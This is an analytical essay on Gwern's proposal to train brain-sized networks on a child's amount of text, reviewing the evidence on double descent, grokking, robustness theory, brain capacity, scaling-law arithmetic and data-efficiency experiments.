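Gwern drafted *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* in 2024 and published it in June 2026. It starts from several facts that the ordinary account of scaling does not explain.

Small models can do more than we would expect if brains used their parameters efficiently. Some neuroscientists think that one synapse is equivalent to thousands of parameters. If so, GPT-3 has less than 1/100,000 of the brain's capacity, yet Gwern finds it hard to name 99,999 other abilities of similar size that a brain has and GPT-3 lacks. If GPT-3 can do something more like a thousandth of what a brain can, the brain uses its capacity wastefully. Developers can also shrink models like GPT-3 a good deal without much harm, which makes the brain look even more wasteful.

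People also forget too much. GPT-3 could sometimes reproduce a page of text after seeing it once in training, while most people can't say which way Lincoln faces on the American penny. Adults remember almost nothing of early childhood, when they had the most synapses. Some people do have extraordinary memories, but many of them have trouble with abstraction. Kim Peek memorised books before the age of two but could not explain common proverbs. Solomon Shereshevsky, a Russian whose memory seemed to have no limit, struggled to recognise faces because he remembered each expression separately.

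The last anomaly concerns adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to make a network go wrong. A change too small for a person to notice can make a network call a photographed panda a gibbon. Researchers described the problem in 2013, and according to Gwern's essay, every defence since then has failed or made the network worse at its job. Attempts to fool people in the same way have had only small effects. One possible reason is that attackers usually work out the changes from a network's weights, and nobody has that access to a brain. But changes designed for one network often fool others too, so lack of access can't be the whole reason.

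Frontier models have become much less prone since 2024 to the simple mistakes Gwern had in mind, which weakens that part of the evidence. Savants are also poor evidence about ordinary minds, because the brain damage or unusual development that gives them exceptional memories may separately cause their trouble with abstraction.

### Memorising, generalising and the proposed recipe

Gwern's explanation is that memorising hinders understanding. Training moves a network towards the nearest set of weights that predicts well, which usually combines memorised text with many shortcuts. The shortcuts also work on most new text, so the loss keeps falling. But they fail on rare and difficult cases, and by then small steps can't move the network from its current solution to a better one.

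The essay describes this as a trade-off between bias, the error from having the wrong general rule, and variance, the error from reacting too much to the particular examples in the data. Gwern thinks language models have low variance and brains have low bias. This is a loose use of the terms, since statisticians usually count memorising as a cause of high variance. The practical claim is that a learner that keeps fewer details should find deeper rules.

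The evidence from language models for the trade-off is mixed. Larger models recall more obscure facts and also reason better, so the two abilities can grow together. But Li found that models of a fixed size have become much better at reasoning without recalling any more facts.

To get a network to the better solution, Gwern proposes reversing most of what developers do now:

- The model would be dense and have more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly more than 100 trillion. It would also have many narrow layers, since wide networks tend to memorise more.
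- It would train on about 100 million words, filtered heavily for quality and variety, with no near-duplicates.
- The learning rate would rise very high and fall again in repeated cycles. High rates would throw the network out of a poor solution (Gwern's "catapulting"), and low rates would let it settle into a better one.

With 100 trillion parameters and 140 million tokens, the model would have about 710,000 parameters per token, the same as the brain's ratio for language. Gwern expects it to do badly for most of its training and then improve suddenly on many tasks at once. Developers could then prune the model to a practical size and train it on ordinary text to teach it the facts it lacks.

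Gwern sees the same pattern in childhood. Children go through stages of making new kinds of mistake before they master a skill, much as a network's loss jumps whenever the learning rate rises. Sleep may also play a part. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has proposed that synapses grow stronger during the day and that the brain weakens them all together at night. Engineers do something similar with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step and makes memorising harder. It is a form of regularisation, meaning any method that discourages a network from fitting every detail of its data.

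### Double descent

The proposal depends on the idea that a very large network can learn from little data without overfitting. The best-known evidence is double descent. In 2019 Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues trained image classifiers of increasing width on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten categories, after deliberately mislabelling some of them. As the networks got wider, their error on new photographs fell, then rose, then fell again. The error peaked at about the width where a network could just fit every training label, including the wrong ones.

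At that width, the network can fit the data in very few ways, so every wrong label distorts the function it learns. A much wider network can fit the same labels in many ways, and training tends to find a fairly smooth one. More parameters can therefore reduce overfitting, contrary to what statisticians had long taught.

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, looked at what changes inside a network. They trained a tiny model to compress lists of 10,000 numbers into two numbers each and then reconstruct them. Each number in a list was zero 99.9% of the time. With few training lists, the model memorised them by giving each one its own direction in the two-dimensional space. With about 5,000 or more, it instead represented five of the 10,000 underlying features and largely ignored the rest, which also worked for new lists. With training sets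 between these sizes, more data made its predictions on new lists worse. Adam Jermyn and Marius Hobbhahn each reproduced the pattern, although Jermyn's model didn't start to generalise until it had 20,000 lists.

Two of Jermyn's further experiments bear on Gwern's recipe. When one list appeared five times among 30,000, the model memorised it in place of one of the five general features, which supports Gwern's insistence on removing duplicates. But the model learned general features only once each had appeared about ten times in the data, and changing the weight decay made no difference. If language is similar, a small collection of text will contain too few examples of many rules for a model to learn them, however strongly developers regularise it. That comparison is very uncertain, because Jermyn's model has only two hidden numbers and the pattern was less tidy in slightly larger models.

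### Grokking

Double descent shows that a large network can avoid overfitting. Gwern needs the stronger claim that a network which has already memorised its data can go on to find the rule behind it. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported such a case in 2022 and called it grokking.

Researchers trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers start again from zero after 96, as clock hours do after 12. In the division task, the network saw half of the 9,312 possible equations and had to work out the others. Within 1,000 steps it got nearly all of its training equations right but almost none of the rest. After nearly a million steps, it could do those too. Weight decay helped more than the other changes they tried.

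Gwern's explanation is that memorising 4,656 separate answers takes large, precisely set weights. Weight decay keeps shrinking these weights, and random variation in training keeps changing them, until the network leaves that solution. A general rule needs smaller weights and works over a wider range of weight values, so once the network finds one, it tends to keep it.

The change is more gradual than it appears from the scores. Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a network that had grokked addition modulo 113 and found that it turned each number into an angle and added by rotation. This mechanism had been developing steadily while the scores on new equations were still flat. Gwern describes the long plateau as the network thinking over facts it has already learned.

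Hinton, by contrast, told AIhub that very large networks like his digit network avoid overfitting because they stop learning early. They soon make no errors on the training data, and then little error is left to change the weights. His network had a brain-like ratio of parameters to examples and generalised well without a long period of extra training. Digit recognition is an easy task, so harder ones might still need the extra training, but the ratio alone doesn't imply that brains learn by grokking.

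### Bubeck and Sellke's theorem

For the link between size and robustness, Gwern relies on a theorem that Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021. It concerns how sharply a network's output can change when its input changes a little. Mathematicians measure this by the Lipschitz constant, which is high for a network that an attacker can easily fool with tiny changes. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the theorem gives a lower limit:

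Lipschitz constant ≥ √(n × d / p)

Here n is the number of training examples, d is the number of values in each input, and p is the number of parameters. The theorem applies when the labels contain some noise, the network's training error is below the noise level, and the inputs meet a condition on how they are spread out, called isoperimetry.

A network needs only about n parameters to fit n labels. With that many, the lower limit on how sharply its output changes with its input is √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. Lowering this limit to about 1 takes n × d parameters. MNIST has 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, so a network with 60,000 parameters could fit the labels, but small changes to its input could have effects about 28 times as large as in a smooth fit. A smooth fit takes up to 47 million parameters. The practical figure is lower because neighbouring pixels are usually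 alike, so d overstates how much the images vary.

Hinton's network, with half a billion parameters, is well above the threshold, and a brain may be too. With 10,000 synapses per fixation, a brain has enough synapses if the input from one fixation varies in fewer than 10,000 independent ways, which seems plausible after the eye and the early visual system have removed most of the redundancy. But the theorem only rules out smoothness in small networks and doesn't guarantee it in large ones, so a network of any size could still be easy to fool.

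### How the essay reaches 100 trillion parameters

Gwern uses these results to make a rough estimate of model size. Bubeck and Sellke roughly estimated that networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were at least 100 times too small to be robust. Networks that grok are also much larger than their tasks seem to need. Gwern assumes that a factor of 100 also applies to language and that a model at GPT-4's level has about 1 trillion parameters, which gives 100 trillion parameters.

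None of these steps accounts for how little data the model would see. The theorem's threshold rises with the number of examples, so a smaller dataset needs a smaller model. If each of the 140 million tokens is an example described by 10,000 numbers, n × d is 1.4 trillion. The network in the grokking experiment had about 86 parameters for each training equation, and at that ratio this model would have only 12 billion. Gwern wants the model to be large compared with everything people might write, not just with the sample, but the essay gives no way to calculate that size. The figure of 100 trillion is therefore a guess that happens to match the popular figure for the brain.

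The compute required depends mostly on how many passes the model makes through its data. By the 6ND rule, one pass with 100 trillion parameters and 140 million tokens takes 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, about a seventh of Chinchilla's training compute. In the grokking experiment, a million steps amounted to roughly 110,000 passes. The same number of passes here would take 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, ten times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. Gwern hopes that high learning rates will make the process much shorter. Goedecke's *Overtraining as the path to human-like AI* reports an estimate by Claude Fable that the plan would cost $3 billion to $10 billion.

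### Whether brains have capacity to spare

If brains are greatly over-parameterised, people should be able to lose many synapses without much harm. Gwern cites children who have had a hemispherectomy, an operation in which surgeons remove or disconnect half of the cerebrum to stop severe epilepsy. Many of them grow up able to walk, talk and go to school. Granovetter and colleagues (2022) asked 40 people who had such operations in childhood to tell apart pairs of faces and pairs of words. They were right more than 80% of the time, though less often than people with both hemispheres.

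This fits the argument but is a weak test of it, and it can't support a ratio in the millions, because losing a hemisphere removes only about half of the synapses. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that halving a model with 200 trillion parameters trained on 280 million tokens would raise its loss by 0.0014, from about 3.5. The formula was never meant for such a model, but any learner with so many parameters relative to its data should perform almost as well with half of them.

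The recovery also has other explanations. The two hemispheres have similar layouts and overlapping functions, so each can partly replace the other. A young brain can also use an area for a new function, which isn't the same as having idle capacity. When language moves to the right hemisphere after early damage to the left, spatial skills often suffer, as if the two were competing for space. The operation usually leaves lasting weakness on one side of the body and loss of half the visual field. Adults who lose the same tissue to a stroke recover much less.

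A few people with hydrocephalus, a buildup of fluid inside the skull, live fairly normal lives with only a very thin layer of brain around the fluid. In 2007, doctors described one such person, a French civil servant with a family and an IQ of 75. A scan can't show how many synapses such a person has lost, because the fluid may have compressed much of the tissue instead of destroying it.

Gwern also finds it odd that brain size matters so little to intelligence. Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) combined studies of more than 8,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, so differences in volume are associated with about 6% of the variation in IQ. But people's brains don't differ much in volume, so the effect of a large increase could still be large. The standard deviation is roughly 10%, and a brain 10% larger than average is associated with about 3.6 extra IQ points.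 If volume were the cause and each further 10% increase added the same number of points, doubling a brain's volume would add about 26.

The correlation between brain size and test scores could count against the idea that brains have spare capacity, because a greatly over-parameterised learner should gain almost nothing from more parameters. However, the correlation may partly reflect childhood nutrition and health, which affect both brain size and test scores. Volume is also a poor measure of the number of synapses, since brains of the same size can differ in how densely their cells are packed and connected.

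The third piece of evidence is the pruning of synapses in childhood. In the 1970s, Peter Huttenlocher found that the density of synapses in the frontal cortex of one- and two-year-olds was about 50% above the adult level. A two-year-old has heard only about a ninth as many words as an 18-year-old, so the ratio of synapses to words is highest when children are learning to talk.

Pruning shows that an adult can manage with fewer synapses than a toddler has, but it doesn't show that the lost synapses did nothing. The wiring itself holds information, so removing a synapse may be a way of learning. Children also lose synapses during the years when they learn most of what they know, whereas in Gwern's model pruning would become possible only after learning.

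Gwern adds examples from insects, such as dragonflies that home in on their prey using just 16 neurons. But most of that circuit is innate, and an innate skill may need far fewer connections than the ability to learn new skills. Nobody has directly measured a brain's spare capacity.

### Objections to the proposal

A network does not have to overfit before it generalises. With suitable regularisation, it can improve steadily on new data from the start, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that the bump in double descent mostly disappears if training stops at the best moment. A network that takes a million steps to grok may have had poor settings. Gwern can accept much of this, since the recipe includes heavy regularisation. Even if generalisation does not require a sudden late jump, a larger network might still learn better rules.

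Critics also doubt that we can learn much about language models from grokking. It proves that a network can find a rule long after memorising its data, but modular arithmetic has a short, exact rule with no exceptions. Nobody knows whether language has such rules. Goedecke thinks it may, because the structure of language reflects the structure of the world and of human thought.

Ordinary language models might already undergo a form of grokking. Goedecke discusses research in which a model's memorisation rose smoothly during training while its benchmark scores rose a little, fell, and then rose a lot. This looks like grokking, but a model that needs some facts before it can generalise from them would produce the same curve. Goedecke reads Gwern as claiming that at least one more large jump remains, mainly on the evidence that people generalise better than models do.

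The most obvious weakness is that no one has trained such a model. Yearly contests to train good models on small amounts of text have produced no leap of the kind Gwern predicts, and neither has a test with 9 billion parameters. Goedecke expects Gwern to reply that these models were too small to memorise enough of their data, or didn't train for long enough. That may be true, but Gwern could say the same after a failure at 1 trillion or 10 trillion parameters. Patel objects that, under the Chinchilla formula, even an infinitely large model would cut the data needed only about tenfold, while people need thousands to millions of times less data than models do. Gwern answers that a formula fitted to ordinary training is weak evidence about a different kind of training.

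### Smaller tests and what would refute the idea

Gwern suggests trying the method on arithmetic before anyone spends billions. Researchers would collect very hard problems, such as the hardest 0.1% as ranked by an existing model, and keep them out of training. They would then train small models of several sizes with many learning-rate schedules, and fit a scaling law to the results on the hard problems alone.

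A promising schedule would make errors on those problems fall with a steeper exponent as scale increases. Its models might be worse on average at first, because ordinary models do well on common problems by memorising and approximating, but the steeper exponent means their error must eventually fall below that of ordinary models. Researchers could then look inside the better model, as Nanda and colleagues did, to check that it had learned a real method of arithmetic.

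The test needs some updating, because Gwern chose arithmetic when models at GPT-4's level still failed at it in odd ways, and reasoning models have since become very good at mathematics. Arithmetic would still be a fair test if models had to answer without writing out their working, because writing it out can hide the lack of any reliable method inside the network.

In the other proposed test, researchers would train small image networks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with the same kind of learning-rate schedule, then test them on drawings, damaged photographs and adversarial examples. Existing networks usually lose some accuracy when they are made robust. Under most theories of adversarial examples, it would be surprising if an unusual learning-rate schedule alone made a network more robust without reducing its accuracy. Much of the work would need only one graphics chip.

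A small, robust network would support one part of Gwern's case and weaken another. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so n × d is about 150 million. If a network with 1 million parameters fitted the data and was robust, its training method would matter more than its size, and there would be less reason to build a model with 100 trillion parameters. Gwern allows for this possibility because a small network might be robust if it found the true rule.

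Gwern describes success in detail but doesn't say when researchers should give up, and he warns that early attempts may seem to fail because of bugs, poor settings or too little training. A fair test would therefore fix the range of schedules, the number of passes and the model sizes in advance. If the exponent on hard problems stayed the same throughout that range, and making models more robust still reduced their accuracy, there would be strong reason to doubt the claim about training. Researchers would need to test the claim about size separately, by training ever larger models on the same small and varied dataset, each with the best regularisation they can find. That claim would fail if performance on hard problems levelled off far below the human level while the models were still growing.

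## Whether size explains how little data humans need

Some estimates of how much language people encounter are lower than Patel's 200 million words by adulthood. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) mentions 2 million to 7 million words a year for children, which would come to 36 million to 126 million by age 18. Even on Patel's figure, 10 trillion tokens of training text is about 36,000 times what a person encounters, and 100 trillion is about 360,000 times.

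These ratios compare how much data each learner receives, not how much each would need to learn the same things. A frontier model also learns dozens of languages and far more facts than any person knows. Still, the gap is so large that many people suspect it comes from the most obvious difference between the two, the brain's far greater number of connections. Larger models do learn more from each token, but how much more is less clear.

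### Whether sights and sounds close the gap

One reply is that people learn from much more than words. Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood if sensory input is included. At 100 billion, an AI model's training text would be only 100 to 1,000 times what a person takes in.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in 2024 that children get more data than models do. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres in total, and LeCun assumed that each carries 10 bytes per second. A four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours would then have received 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes, over 50 times as much as a text collection of 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each. But recordings from guinea-pig retinas suggest that each fibre carries about 10 bits per second, not 10 bytes, and the two eyes see mostly the same scene. Correcting for both reduces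 the child's total to about 9 × 10¹³ bytes, roughly the size of a training set of 40 trillion tokens.

Blind people provide a better test than any count of bytes of whether people need a huge volume of sensory data to become intelligent. Byrnes estimates that more than 99% of the data from the senses is visual, so someone blind from birth grows up with less than 1% of the usual amount. Yet blind people are about as capable as sighted people at anything that doesn't depend on sight, which is strong evidence that the volume isn't necessary. Helen Keller lost both sight and hearing at 19 months, learned language through touch, and graduated from college. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that blind and deaf people may do worse on language tasks but often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

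Blind children still handle objects, move around, and hear or feel the results of their actions. A small amount of this experience may teach them what sighted children learn from a much larger amount of vision. The evidence therefore counts against the volume of data as an explanation, but not against experience of the physical world.

Patel also argues that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words and are just as intelligent as hearing people. This argument is less convincing, because a deaf child who grows up among fluent signers may see about as much language as a hearing child hears.

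### How much data infinite size could save

Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast considers whether a model as large as the brain would need as little data as a person. By Patel's figures, such a model would be only 20 times the size of today's, so developers could plausibly build it. But Patel argues that under the Chinchilla formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, even an infinitely large model would still need more data than a person. A larger model needs less data only because its size term, A/N^α, is smaller, and that term can't fall below zero.

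Suppose a model has the compute-optimal split between N parameters and D tokens. The condition for that split is αA/N^α = βB/D^β, so the size term is β/α times the data term. Together they come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. An infinitely large model has no size term, so if it reaches the same loss with D′ tokens, its data term must equal that whole sum:

B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

Cancelling B and rearranging gives the saving:

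D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the original constants this is 1.84^3.51, or about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. If the model instead becomes k times as large, its size term shrinks by a factor of k^α, and the saving is

D/D′ = (1 + (β/α) × (1 − k^(−α)))^(1/β)

For k = 20, this is about 4.5. The constants from Besiroglu and colleagues' replication lower both figures, to 7.1 for infinite size and 4.1 for a factor of 20, which slightly strengthens Patel's case. An infinitely large model would need about 190 billion tokens to match Chinchilla's loss, nearly 700 times the 280 million that a person gets.

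However, the derivation starts from a compute-optimal model, and developers usually train on much more text than is compute-optimal. A model trained that way has a large size term and a small data term, so enlarging it would save more data. The table applies the corrected constants to two such models. The last one is Claude Opus 4, which Nesov guesses has 450 billion active parameters.

| Starting model | Tokens per parameter | Saving with 20 times the parameters | Saving with infinitely many |
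|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal | About 20 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 1,900 | 63 | 166 |
| Nesov's guess for Opus 4 | 60 | 7.4 | 15 |

Patel's limit of about 10 is therefore far too low for a small, heavily trained model, but roughly right for a large one if Nesov's guess is close. Even with a 166-fold reduction in data, an infinitely large model would need 90 billion tokens to match the small Llama 3, more than 300 times as many as a person gets.

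Gwern replies that the formula is unsuited to this question. It describes one kind of transformer, with mostly standard settings, trained on a single pass through average text, and Hoffmann and colleagues weren't trying to save data. Gwern considers the result only a lower limit on how sample-efficient networks could be with other training methods, and researchers have already improved on it by repeating data, using stronger regularisation and combining several models.

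### Experiments with limited text

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues studied repeated text in 2023 and found that up to about four passes through the same text are nearly as good as new text. They adapted the Chinchilla formula by replacing the number of tokens with an effective number:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of extra passes, and R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. However many times a model repeats its text, the effective amount of data never exceeds (1 + R*) times the unique amount. The formula also implies that extra passes never do harm.

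In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, less than a person gets, without limiting compute. With ordinary settings, the loss on new text rose after too many passes over the data. Adding parameters eventually raised it too, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

Much stronger weight decay solved the problem. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, the loss fell steadily as the models grew. The researchers measured the benefit by estimating how much text the standard method would need to reach the same loss. By this measure, a single model with 1.4 billion parameters was 2.09 times as data-efficient as the best standard model.

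Training several models separately, from different random starting weights, and averaging their predictions helped more. Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, combined this way, were 3.75 times as data-efficient as the standard method. Extrapolating to infinitely many models of infinite size gave an estimate of 5.17 times. The gain seems to be about the same at larger scales, since the loss fell at a similar rate under all the methods as data increased.

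Q Labs' later benchmark, *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), reports that an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, with 18 billion parameters in total, learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model would from a billion. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) got a smaller improvement by training models to predict the next token from both the full text and a copy with random gaps. The gaps make it harder for the models to rely on memorised details.

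The largest gain in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) came from a model that had already been trained on a large amount of text. The researchers further trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on 73 billion tokens with the original settings averaged 39.2%. Some of the gain came from better settings, since smaller batches alone raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5%.

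| Experiment | Unique text | What changed | Gain in data efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 200–400 million tokens | Gaps in the input, on top of strong weight decay | About 1.3 times |
| Kim and colleagues | 200 million tokens | One model, strong weight decay | 2.09 times |
| Kim and colleagues | 200 million tokens | Five models | 3.75 times |
| Kim and colleagues | 200 million tokens | Infinite size and number (extrapolated) | 5.17 times |
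| Q Labs | 100 million tokens | An ensemble with 18 billion parameters | 10 times |
| Kim and colleagues | 4 billion tokens of mathematics | Eight models, further training | 17.5 times |

The gains overlap and have different baselines, so they can't simply be multiplied. Multiplying Q Labs's tenfold gain by the sevenfold saving from infinite size counts some of the benefit of size twice and still gives only about 70, which leaves a factor of more than 500 of the 36,000 unexplained.

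### What these experiments say about size

The experiments support Gwern's complaint about the formula. Xu and colleagues trained models on 100 million tokens, and their best loss from a single pass was 4.87, with 72 million parameters. The corrected Chinchilla formula gives 5.18 for that model, so the two sets of losses are at least roughly comparable, although the text and tokenizer differed. The formula gives 4.29 for an infinitely large model that reads 100 million tokens once. With repeated passes and strong weight decay, a model with only 1.4 billion parameters reached 3.34, so the formula's limit at infinite size doesn't hold for other ways of training.

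But size itself contributed little once the training method was good. Kim and colleagues estimate that going from 1.4 billion parameters to infinitely many would raise a single model's data efficiency only from 2.09 to 2.29, a saving of about 9% of the text. If that extrapolation is right, a single model trained on 200 million tokens would gain almost nothing from being as large as a brain.

Ensembles complicate this, because they too use more parameters. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the predicted limit for a single model of any size. Extra connections may help more when they form several partly independent learners than when they enlarge a single one, though nobody knows whether the brain benefits this way.

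Xu and colleagues also found that size and data don't act separately, as the Chinchilla formula assumes. Under that formula, going from 100 million to 400 million tokens should lower every model's loss by the same amount. In their experiments it helped large models more. They fitted a new formula that combines the two terms before raising them to a power:

L = 0.306 + (39.3/N^0.796 + 92.4/U^0.697)^0.179

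N is the number of parameters and U is the number of unique tokens, both in billions. The researchers fitted both formulas to the smaller datasets and used them to predict the results for 400 million tokens. The new formula's typical error was about a fifth of the Chinchilla formula's.

Under the new formula, size reduces the need for data slightly more than under the old one. The new formula predicts that an infinitely large model would need about 13 times less text to match a model with 20 million parameters trained on 400 million tokens, the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. That is close to Patel's factor of 10, even though the formula comes from experiments designed to save data.

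All of these fits come from models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, so they can't rule out the sudden improvement at 10 trillion or 100 trillion that Gwern predicts from the proposed high learning rates. But the smooth curves show no sign of it, so the case for a brain-sized model can't rest on the trends measured so far.

### Training models on a child's share of words

In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest, researchers train language models on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child might hear by the age of 13. A smaller track has a limit of 10 million. According to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the winners of the first contest beat Llama 2 on the organisers' tests, although Meta had trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens. The tests mostly cover grammar and sentence comprehension, which take much less text to learn than facts do.

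*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that entries that used more compute generally did better. None of the entries that learned from images as well as text beat the organisers' baseline. This suggests that simply adding pictures doesn't make today's models learn language much faster, though the teams used captioned pictures, which are quite unlike a child's experience.

For the third contest, in 2025, the organisers limited most models to a billion words of reading, including repeats, because they thought it unrealistic for a child to hear the same words dozens or hundreds of times. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that no new entry in the main 100-million-word track beat the baselines built on the previous year's winning design. The best of those baselines averaged 63.0 on the language tests, and the best new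 entry 58.4.

The models lag much further behind people in some abilities than in others. BLiMP tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one, and some of the small models did about as well on it as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. On GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding, they still scored below people. They also couldn't reliably learn a new task from examples in a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier research in which the attention circuits for this developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about 9 to 18 times as much language as a person gets by adulthood.

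Models may therefore need little more text than children do to learn basic grammar, and the gap of 36,000 is a poor guide to any one ability. But the contest doesn't test the effect of size. The main baseline had about 120 million parameters, fewer than one per token of its training text, while a person has hundreds of thousands of synapses per token. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) kept the limits on text for the fourth contest and added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

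### What people already know when they start

Many of the most striking comparisons between human and AI data needs involve learning a new skill. Patel says that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while Waymo and Tesla have needed far more driving data. But the teenager already knows how objects move, what a pedestrian is and what other people are likely to do.

Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2018) tested how much prior knowledge matters by removing familiar cues from a simple video game. In the normal version, players can guess that ladders are for climbing, keys open doors and spikes are dangerous. The researchers replaced objects with plain blocks, textured the background to hide which surfaces a player could stand on, and made things that worked alike look different. They also rotated one version so that gravity pulled sideways. Most of these changes slowed people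 down. When the researchers disguised the main objects at once, the time to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20, and players began to explore almost at random.

A learning program played a smaller version of the game. It did about as well without most of the cues because it had never used them, but it got slower when similar things no longer looked alike. Even in the hardest version, people had an advantage because they knew that objects persist and could move around a space. The experiment shows that familiar cues made people learn at least ten times as fast, but it can't show how they would do with no prior knowledge.

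Fairer comparisons between people and networks often find a smaller gap in how much data they need. Huber et al. (2024), in *Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics*, found that image networks needed about as much data as people to learn new categories. However, people could immediately apply what they learned to new examples, while the networks at first learned details that worked only for the examples they had seen. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* mentions a similar comparison between the vision of transformers and that of newborn chickens raised in virtual reality, which let researchers control everything the chickens saw.

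Earlier knowledge can explain how quickly people pick up a new skill, but it doesn't explain why they need so much less language in total than models do. The 200 million words include everything a person has heard or read since birth, so we still need to explain how a teenager acquires that earlier knowledge from so little data.

Patel also points out that models already have knowledge of their own from pretraining. Developers still hire hundreds of experts to produce examples for each new skill, and reinforcement learning may make a model attempt a single problem hundreds or thousands of times. A trained programmer doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language. However, a frontier model can often use an unfamiliar programming library after reading its manual once. It learns quickly within a prompt and is inefficient mainly when developers train a skill into its weights.

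Size may matter more for self-driving cars than for language models, because the network has to run on the car's own computer. One recent Tesla computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at half a byte each. The brain has about 6,000 synapses for each of those parameters. A network that is too small can need an enormous amount of extra data, as the small Llama 3 model illustrates. But the memory limit of a car's computer can't explain why the largest language models, which run in data centres, need so much text.

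### What evolution could have supplied

Perhaps the count of the data humans learn from should start before birth. *How does the human brain compare to deep learning* suggests that most of the training that produces a human mind took place during evolution, so learning within a lifetime is more like fine-tuning a model than training one from scratch.

Patel objects that the genome is too small for this. It has about 3 billion letters, and only 1–2% of them code for proteins. Patel counts the genome as 3 gigabytes, but each letter is one of four and takes only 2 bits, so the total is about 0.75 gigabytes. A frontier model takes up terabytes. The strengths of the brain's synapses would fill about 118 terabytes, more than 150,000 times the size of the genome, so our DNA can't encode most of them.

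The argument rules out inheriting anything like a trained network, but a small prior can still be useful. Much of a model's storage probably holds facts from its training text, which nobody inherits. A person's 280 million tokens of language contain about a billion bits of information, if each token has four characters and each character adds about one bit. The genome has 6 billion bits, and although only part of it affects the brain, that part could still be significant compared with the information in the language.

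Some evidence suggests that a compact prior can help a network. Lee and colleagues (*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, 2026) first trained a language model on patterns from simple simulated grids, in which each cell changes according to its neighbors. To predict the patterns, the model had to infer a different hidden rule each time. After about 160 million tokens, it learned ordinary text roughly 1.5 times as fast as a model that started from scratch. Starting with ten times as many tokens of web text helped less. The patterns contained no words or facts, so they must have taught the model something general about finding rules. A factor of 1.5 is small compared with the gap in data between humans and models, but evolution had far longer to search for useful priors.

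Patel thinks that evolution mainly found good settings for learning and good loss functions, which are the measures a learner tries to improve. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone argued in an interview with Patel that the loss functions were the more important discovery. In this view, innate rewards such as relief from hunger, approval from others and the pleasure of finding something new direct a child's learning towards what matters.

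Video games offer some support for this. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to do many things correctly before scoring any points, so a program that learns only from points gets almost no guidance. Programs that also receive rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations do much better. DeepMind's Agent57 used such rewards to beat a standard human score on all 57 games in a well-known collection, though it needed far more play than a person would.

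Children don't always seem to use their curiosity well. Gwern notes that they watch the same video hundreds of times and often explore a new game almost at random. As a child, Gwern spent weeks making Mario jump into the first pit of a game just to hear the sound effect. These examples make it doubtful that children need so little data because they choose skillfully what to learn. Byrnes, who studies innate rewards, also doubts that such rewards account for most of the difference between brains and language models.

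### Learning from imagined experience

A learner can also get more out of each real event by imagining others. In model-based reinforcement learning, a program learns to predict the results of its actions. It can then practise on predicted events, which takes compute but no new data.

DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues described in 2023, learned more than 150 tasks in this way with the same settings. Finding diamonds in the game Minecraft takes thousands of steps with few rewards along the way, and DreamerV3 was the first program to learn to do it from scratch, without copying people. Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned the task from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the real game during training. It did much better than earlier programs that used 100 times as much data.

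EfficientZero V2, from 2024, adds planning. Before acting, it compares the predicted results of several moves, and it re-examines old experience as its predictions improve. After the equivalent of two hours' play on each of 26 Atari games, its average score was 2.43 times the human score, and its median was 1.29 times. It beat the human score in only 15 of the games, and in some it did very poorly. In Private Eye, where rewards are rare and a player has to explore for a long time, it scored 100 points, while people scored about 70,000.

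These programs show that a learner can use more compute to make up for having less data, at least in a game. The brain might do the same, since on the middle estimate it uses hundreds of times as much compute per word as a large model. Byrnes, however, doesn't think imagination explains why people need so little experience. He argues that someone replaying a memory or thinking through a chess game mostly can't pay attention to anything else, so imagined experience replaces real experience instead of adding to it. In his view, a program that has played 100 real games and 40 million imagined ones has still needed 40 million games, and a person doesn't have time for that many, real or imagined. The objection would be weaker if brains could run such simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time, but Byrnes finds that implausible.

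### Combining the explanations

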